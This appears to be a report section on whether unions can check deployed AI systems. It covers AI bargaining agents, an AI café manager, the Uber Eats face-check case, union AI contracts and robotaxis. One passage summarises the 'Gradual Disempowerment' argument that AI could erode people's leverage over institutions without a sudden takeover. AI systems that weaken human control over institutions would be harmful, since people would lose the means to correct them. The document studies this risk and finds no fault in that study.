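Workers who each bargain through a cheap AI agent could end up worse off if hiring firms can afford better ones. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that Anthropic let AI agents trade personal goods for its employees, and in runs that mixed two models, the stronger one won better deals. A union could buy access to a strong model for all its members. The experiment involved goods such as snowboards and ping-pong balls, so applying its results to wage bargaining is an inference.

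There is little evidence from unions themselves. *The Future of Cyberunions in the Era of AI-Based Automation of Work* proposes a study of AI as a tool for unions, with field research and workshops where members would design tools, but reports no results. In the workshops on manager clones run by Hu and colleagues, participants imagined workers using a clone to catch a boss contradicting what they had said on another day. In one invented story, staff used the clone to expose a series of mistakes, and the manager was demoted.

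Coordinating prices through a shared agent is legally risky for the self-employed. If 300 contractors tell the same software to reject anything below $20, they have created a written record of something that looks like price-fixing. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, alleging that its software helped competing landlords align their rents. Prosecutors could make a similar argument about such contractors. The European Commission's 2022 guidelines protect collective agreements with platforms, but a minimum price that workers impose on hundreds of unrelated clients is harder to defend.

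Using shared agents to warn of requesters who don't pay, compare demands for proof or file data requests should be much safer, because none of these involves agreeing on a price. Employees who bargain through a union can also coordinate on pay.

### Thirty people under one AI manager

Suppose a company employs thirty people in three cafés, and an AI agent sets their rotas and decides whether to approve their shift changes. The agent often cancels shifts the evening before, so each person loses about one $100 shift a month.

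Each of the thirty workers can complain to the agent, and some will get a shift back. The most persuasive will do best and may then lose interest in a joint complaint. If the thirty keep a shared record, they can check whether the agent treats day and night staff differently. With 15 people in each group and the approval rates in the earlier example, the check would need about 20 decisions per person.

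They could take that record to the owner, who can change the agent's instructions or replace it. Their best demands are probably ones that don't rely on the agent's judgement or memory, since Luna lost its own handbook. They could ask for a named person to hear appeals, and for full pay for any shift cancelled with less than 48 hours' notice, which the payroll system could apply automatically. A one-day strike would cost each of them $100, which they would get back in about a month if they won the cancellation pay. Thirty people can also see who worked during the strike, so free riding would be difficult.

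The AI manager makes the thirty worse off in one way, because it could replace strikers faster than a human manager could. Luna offered some applicants a job after one short phone call, and an agent could hold dozens of such calls overnight. American employers can legally hire permanent replacements for people who strike over pay. The cafés would still have to train the new staff, and the agent might choose badly, as Luna seems to have done when it recommended someone who had missed the first interview. On balance, the thirty are in much the same position as the staff of any small firm.

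### Three hundred people and many agents

Now suppose 300 people each do one $20 task through a marketplace like RentAHuman. At 1.7 tasks per requester, they have worked for about 180 requesters. The agents reject 45 of the photographs for reasons the workers find unconvincing.

Those 45 people have little chance on their own. Each has lost $20, nobody will hire a lawyer over that, and some of the principals may be impossible to trace. The agents gave different reasons, so the workers would find no shared rule to challenge even if they compared notes. In a strike, each requester would lose only one or two tasks.

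Together, the workers could still see that in all 45 cases the marketplace let the client's side decide whether the work deserved payment. They could ask the marketplace to have a human review rejected proof and to publish each requester's rejection rate. The marketplace could do both by changing its own terms, so the workers wouldn't need to win over 180 separate clients.

The 300 workers' bargaining power is hard to judge. They are only one in 2,600 of RentAHuman's advertised profiles, but they may be a large part of the real workforce if few of the others have ever finished a task. Publicity is probably their best way to apply pressure, as it was for the Mechanical Turk workers who wrote to Jeff Bezos and got a better way of being paid. They are much less likely to win higher prices, because each requester sets its own and agreeing on a minimum could expose the workers to a lawsuit.

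## Could organised workers be a check on deployed AI systems?

The thirty café workers could probably get their employer to pay for cancelled shifts, which would protect them from the worst problem with their AI manager. But AI systems also affect customers, patients and passengers, who have no union to negotiate for them. A check on AI would have to protect these people too, by detecting harm and making the system's owner stop it.

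To act as a check on an AI system, a group needs to know what the system actually does. It also needs the power to penalise the owner, for example through a strike, a fine or a successful lawsuit, and enough independence that the owner can't silence it by dismissing its members or cutting off its money. Its interests also have to be close enough to the public's that it objects when people outside the group are harmed.

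### What workers see first

The strongest argument for organised workers as a check on deployed AI systems is what they collectively know. Suppose a delivery app asks each courier for a selfie every working day, and its software wrongly rejects one selfie in 5,000. A courier who works 250 days a year has about a 5% chance of a wrong rejection that year, and may well blame the lighting. Now suppose the error rate is three times as high for Black couriers. A union with 2,000 members, 500 of them Black, would hear of about 75 wrong rejections a year from its Black members and 75 from the other 1,500. The union could find that pattern in its complaints file, though no single courier could see it.

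The company could find it too, but it has less reason to look, and it may not record its couriers' ethnicity. Workers also notice failures that harm other people. TechEquity's *Take the Mic* (2025), a report by an American campaign group, cites AI tools that endanger patients by overriding nurses' expertise. A patient may never learn that software played a part in a bad decision, but the nurse whose judgement it overrode knows.

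*Worker Power and Voice in the AI Response* (2024), from Harvard Law School's Center for Labor and Just Economy, argues that protecting workers' say over AI would help protect all of society from its abuse. This protection depends on whether workers can act on what they know.

### The courier whom Uber Eats did not recognise

Pa Edrissa Manjang, who is Black, began delivering for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019. To use the app, he had to pass facial recognition checks on his selfies. He had continual trouble with them, according to *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*, a release from Britain's equality regulator, the EHRC. Uber Eats removed him from the platform in 2021. According to Bates Wells, the law firm that represented him, the company told him it had found "continued mismatches" in his photos.

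Manjang brought an employment tribunal claim in October 2021 for indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone when it puts one group at a disadvantage. The App Drivers and Couriers Union and the Equality and Human Rights Commission helped fund the case. The union argued that the number of selfies the app required amounted to racial harassment.

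Uber Eats tried to have the claim thrown out, but a judge refused after a hearing in May 2022 and largely confirmed that decision in September 2023 (Moss, 2024, *Uber Eats settles driver’s facial recognition discrimination claim*). Meanwhile, according to Biometric Update, Manjang applied to amend his claims three times because Uber Eats kept revealing more about how its checks worked. Uber Eats said humans were involved in the checks, but Manjang said none had been involved in his.

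The two sides settled for an undisclosed sum in March 2024, when the case was two years and five months old and still at a preliminary stage. Manjang got his account back. In BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*, he said the settlement ended a "long and difficult" period.

The union and the regulator together got one courier, Manjang, his work back and some money. He settled before the tribunal could hear the evidence, so it did not rule on whether the software recognises Black couriers less reliably. Settling was a sensible choice for him, but a ruling might have set a precedent for other couriers. The union kept collecting cases of people who had lost their accounts after the software failed to match their faces.

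Ride-hailing drivers had more to lose, because a London driver also needs a licence from Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority. In 2021 the union and Worker Info Exchange said they had found seven drivers who lost their work after failing Uber's identity checks and whose licences TfL then moved to revoke. TfL was making the software's mistakes worse, because a driver without a licence can't work for any other app either.

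TfL had reason to want checks because in 2019 it had found at least 14,000 Uber trips in which unauthorised drivers had put their own photos on other people's accounts. Uber introduced selfie checks the following year. Passengers benefit from knowing that the driver is the right person, but gain nothing when the software rejects a genuine driver because of skin colour. The drivers' interests therefore matched the public's on accuracy and human review, but a demand to scrap the checks would have gone against the public's interests.

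### What unions with more leverage have won

Film and television writers in the United States are much harder to replace than couriers, and they negotiate as one union, the Writers Guild of America. They struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118 days that year.

The writers' contract still allows studios to generate scripts with AI, but it removed much of the financial incentive. A studio that gives a writer an AI draft to rewrite has to disclose where the draft came from, and it can't treat the draft as an existing script in order to pay the writer less or deny them credit. Studios also can't force writers to use AI. The contract provides for regular meetings about companies' current and planned uses of AI. The actors won a rule that studios must get consent and pay to make a digital replica of a performer.

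Neither contract stopped companies from training models on writers' and actors' past work. The contracts were also due to run out in May and June 2026, so the unions had to bargain over AI again within three years, by which time it could do far more of the work.

Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts had leverage because a ship that can't unload in New York or Savannah has few other places to go. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days in October 2024. JPMorgan analysts had estimated that a strike would cost the economy up to $4.5 billion a day. The union won a 62% pay rise over six years and, in a contract its members ratified in February 2025, kept fully automated machinery out of the ports. Employers may add semi-automated cranes, but with guarantees on staffing. Automated cranes are a much older technology than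 AI agents, but bargaining over who controls AI agents would look similar.

Less famous unions have won stronger terms than the writers, who won only disclosure and pay rules. In Columbus, Ohio, the bus company needs the Transport Workers Union's consent before it introduces any autonomous vehicle, according to TechEquity. TechEquity also describes a 2023 contract that gives severance pay to Las Vegas casino workers whose roles are replaced by new technology.

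Of these union agreements, the actors' consent rule went furthest in protecting people outside the unions, but it took a legislature to extend it to them. In 2024 California passed a law, with SAG-AFTRA's support, that voids vague contract terms letting a company replace someone's work with a digital replica, unless the person had a lawyer or a union to negotiate for them. The writers' disclosure rule applies to writers, and nobody has to tell audiences how much of a film was machine-generated. The port agreement protects dockworkers' jobs, but it may make shipping slower or more expensive for the public, although the evidence that automated ports are faster is mixed.

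### When AI can do the work

All of these unions had leverage because the employer needed their members. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people have leverage over institutions in general for the same reason, and that AI could end this leverage without a sudden takeover.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, states and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well, though far from perfectly. People bring this about partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But institutions also treat people tolerably because they can't function without them. A government that relies on income tax needs citizens healthy and educated enough to earn, and an army can't fire on a crowd unless its soldiers are willing to do it. Kulveit and colleagues call this effect of dependence implicit alignment, and think it may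 matter more than voting.

If AI does the work, governments and employers depend less on workers. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on oil revenue and can be less attentive to their citizens because they don't need their taxes. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave the same way. The researchers also expect strikes to lose force when an employer can use AI instead, and workers' share of income to shrink. That share has stayed around 60% of American GDP for over a century.

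Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies and sharing out the money would only move the problem. Citizens who live on state payments would depend on a government that no longer depends on them, which would give it leverage over the people who are supposed to control it. They also expect companies that profit from AI to spend some of the profit on lobbying against limits to it.

The argument is about whole societies over a long period, and much of it is a forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. For workers, it matters more whether the use of AI will be uninterrupted, since a bus company in Columbus can't run driverless buses without the union's consent, however good the buses become. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that companies willing to hand work to AI will eventually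 displace those that are not. Ride-hailing is a better test of that reply than Columbus, where the public bus company has little competition.

### Robotaxis and drivers' leverage in 2026

Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was open to the public in 14 American cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In California alone it completed 1,528,823 rides that month, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Yet robotaxis made up less than 0.5% of Uber's trips, according to the Financial Times (cited in Sellers, 2026, *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union*).

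These figures allow a rough estimate of how robotaxis affect a strike. If a share $r$ of an app's trips is driverless and a share $s$ of its drivers log off, the strike stops at most $(1-r) \times s$ of the trips. If half the drivers log off, the app loses almost 50% of its trips when robotaxis provide 0.5% of them. It loses 45% when robotaxis provide 10%, which Quartz reports as S&P Global's forecast for all American ride-hailing in 2030. At 50%, which S&P expects around 2041, it loses 25%, and less if the robotaxis can work extra hours. By this estimate, drivers have so far lost hardly any of their power to disrupt Uber, at least outside the cities where Waymo is busiest. Passengers can also switch to Waymo's own app during a strike and may not come back, which adds to the harm to Uber but also harms the drivers.

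The evidence on pay points both ways, and nearly all of it comes from Gridwise, the gig-worker app company.

| Period | Cities with robotaxis | Elsewhere or nationwide |
|---|---|---|
| Trips per hour, late 2025 against a year earlier | Down 5.3% | Down 2.6% |
| Hourly pay, year on year, in an earlier analysis | Down 3.8% to 6.9% | Up 1.0% |
| Platform's fee rate, spring 2024 to spring 2026 | Down 17.6% | Up 6.9% |

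The Rideshare Guy's *Data Shows Robotaxis Are Already Cutting Into Driver Pay* reports the hourly pay figures, which cover San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Phoenix. The fee rates come from Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*. In San Francisco, the platform's typical cut of a fare fell from 19.0% to 10.2%, while the typical passenger still paid $16.95 and drivers earned 16% more per quarter. The earnings figure is quarterly, so drivers may have earned more by working longer.

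Gridwise warns that it can't separate the effect of robotaxis from everything else that changed in those cities. Still, one plausible reading is that robotaxis take passengers from human drivers, who then wait longer, and also force Uber and Lyft to take a smaller cut to keep fares competitive and drivers on the road. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages similarly rise in the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete. Two years of data from five cities can't confirm a model of the whole economy, but they do show that a rise in drivers' pay now wouldn't disprove the argument.

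Drivers have had more success with politicians than with the platforms. In the spring of 2026, the Massachusetts governor's office dropped a provision that would in effect have licensed driverless ride-hailing, after meeting labour leaders, including the App Drivers Union (Wilkins, 2026, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, citing the Boston Globe). The union won this while it was still months away from opening contract talks with Uber and Lyft. Governor Maura Healey celebrated its certification on the State House steps that May (Massachusetts Governor's Office, 2026, *Governor Healey, Labor Leaders Celebrate Establishment of First Rideshare Drivers’ Union*). The union's 70,000 drivers are about 1% of the state's residents, a large group of potential voters.

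*Robotaxis vs. Unions* (Barrientos) reports that New York's governor also withdrew a proposal to allow driverless services outside New York City after a taxi union mobilised 170,000 drivers. *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that an Illinois bill for a pilot programme had stalled by November, while drivers raised fears for their jobs and Waymo's cars mapped Chicago. Bills stall for many reasons, so the delay can't be attributed to the drivers alone.

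They also had a powerful ally in Uber, which has lobbied to slow down fully driverless fleets because a company like Waymo, with its own cars and its own app, could offer rides without it. In New Jersey, Uber's lobbyists proposed that human drivers handle at least 85% of any robotaxi operator's rides during a three-year pilot, Sellers writes. Manny Pastreich, president of the service workers' union 32BJ SEIU, said the pressure had helped delay driverless cars but that the union wasn't counting on Uber's support to last. Relying on that support would be unwise, because a former executive told the Financial Times, "For AVs to scale, drivers have to lose," and Uber has put more than $10 billion into vehicles and stakes in driverless-car companies.

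Kulveit and colleagues predict corporate lobbying on this scale, although here companies were lobbying on both sides. *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year Lobbying* (Jefferson, 2026) reports the two companies' combined spending in New York State for the first half of 2026. Most of it seems to have gone on car insurance, since an Uber-backed group campaigning on that issue reported $12.7 million.

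Some drivers are trying to trade their current leverage for lasting gains. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes a Washington, DC, bill that would let robotaxis in but limit them to 200 per operator and 800 in the city. It would also give ride-hailing drivers the right to bargain collectively and charge operators 7.5 cents a mile. For three years, a quarter of the fees left after running costs would go to retraining displaced drivers. If all 800 cars drove 100 miles a day, the mileage fee would raise about $2.2 million a year, and the retraining share would be at most $550,000, enough for perhaps a hundred people at $5,500 each.

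*Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union asked for a fee of 50 cents to $1 on every robotaxi ride to pay for a "driver transition fund". A 50-cent fee on California's September robotaxi rides would have raised about $764,000. The union said Waymo had lowered its members' pay but admitted it had no hard data, only screenshots in a group chat. British Uber drivers were in the same position before they pooled their records.

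So far, the drivers' position fits a weaker version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They still have leverage because the apps still need them. Platforms with human drivers remain more profitable and adaptable than robotaxi fleets, according to Maryland Smith's *Why Uber's Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026). Drivers have used their leverage to win delays, and rights that would be worth less once the drivers were gone.

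### Do unions speak for anyone else?

Robotaxis are also the best example for people who think unions are a bad check on AI systems. When the Teamsters rallied in Boston for an ordinance on driverless cars, their local president called the vehicles "a serious threat to public safety, our communities, and the livelihoods" of professional drivers (Teamsters press release, 2025). But the ordinance would have banned commercial driverless service until a committee of city officials and union representatives had studied its effects on traffic and employment, according to Reason's *Union-Backed Boston Ordinance Would Require Drivers in Driverless Waymos* (2025). Even after the study, each car would have needed a human operator on board, according to Bloomberg's *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025).

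The safety evidence doesn't support unions that want to keep robotaxis out of cities. In a 2025 study covering 56.7 million miles, Waymo's own researchers reported that its robotaxis had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. Waymo has an interest in that result, but the gap is so large that a modest bias would not close it. If the figure is even roughly right, keeping robotaxis out of a city to protect drivers' jobs means more injured passengers and pedestrians. A union could openly defend that trade-off as protecting livelihoods, but it can't claim to be acting as a safety check.

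The objection shows that unions are unreliable judges of whether a system should exist, but they are much better at reporting how it fails. In the cases of the courier's face check, the nurse's overruled judgement and the driver's unexplained deactivation, the member who complains and the public both want the system to get it right. Outsiders should therefore take unions' reports of errors more seriously than their verdicts on whole technologies.

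A related complaint is that union vetoes hold up useful systems. Understanding AI's *Unions want to ban driverless taxis* foresees a future in which robotaxis are everywhere in Republican states and illegal in Democratic ones. Delay is a real drawback, and the DC bill would cause a lot of it. Even if the council passes the bill this year, paid service is unlikely before 2028. But unions have mostly settled for conditions, such as staffing requirements on the docks and pay rules in Hollywood, and a time limit can keep conditions from becoming a veto. Under the DC bill, an application counts as approved if the transport department misses its deadline.

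A harder point to answer is that most people managed by AI have no union. Only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to one. The Center for Labor and a Just Economy proposes that workers in every workplace that uses AI to monitor staff or make serious decisions about them should elect an "AI impact monitor". The monitor would get paid training, take up complaints with a human manager, and send anonymised records to regulators, who would have to publish them. Commissions of unions and employers would set minimum standards for each industry. *Strike while AI is hot*, by the British think tank IPPR, proposes giving all workers a fund to spend on representation or training, and putting workers on company boards.

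There is a precedent for monitors in workplace safety. British unions have appointed safety representatives since the 1970s, and Reilly, Paci and Holl found in 1995 that factories with union-appointed safety committees had roughly half the serious injuries of those where management decided alone, though better-run factories may be more likely to have such committees. An elected monitor without a union would have less protection, because the employer could stop paying the monitor and nobody else would strike over it. Without independence, the role could become what TechEquity calls "participation washing", in which workers' presence is used to endorse a harmful system.

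Finally, bargaining covers working conditions, and an employer who buys an AI system can't change how its developer trained it. But the employer can change the instructions, the data and the decisions it hands over, which cause many of the problems workers complain about. Only the developer's own staff can press for more. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025, which suggests that an organisation has to keep up such pressure and that one petition isn't enough.

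### Beside regulators, courts and auditors

Workers could never be the only check on AI, but they could make the others work better.

| Check | Its main strength | Where it falls short | What workers could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Fines and binding orders | Often learn of harm late | Early reports from many workplaces |
| Courts | Compensation and precedent | Slow and expensive | Claimants, money and pooled evidence |
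| Outside auditors | Technical tests of the system | Depend on access from the owner | Facts about how people really use it |

Regulators can impose larger costs on a company than any drivers' union could, such as the Dutch authority's €290 million fine on Uber. Workers' complaints can prompt regulators to act, as French drivers' complaints did in that case. A union that sends a regulator 150 documented face-check failures, sorted by ethnicity, saves it months of investigation. The regulator can also protect the public from a union's self-interest, because it has to weigh passengers' safety as well as drivers' jobs.

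Manjang's case needed a union and a public body to pay for it, and it still ended in a settlement without a ruling. A union could bring several similar claims at once, so that one settlement wouldn't end the matter. But to get a ruling, it would have to find members willing to refuse a good offer, which is a lot to ask of someone who has lost an income.

Auditors can run tests that workers can't, such as feeding thousands of matched photographs through face-recognition software. But they generally test only what the owner shows them. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. The law leaves employers room to decide that their tools aren't covered. Recruiters and managers know which tools their company uses and whether anyone overrules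 the tools' scores.

All this evidence comes from platforms, warehouses and large employers. An audit would go out of date faster at a workplace run by an AI agent, because the owner can replace the model and keep the agent's name, as Andon Labs did with Luna. An auditor could test whether the new model is quicker to recommend dismissal. Staff could record how it treats them each day, and would probably be the first to notice a change.
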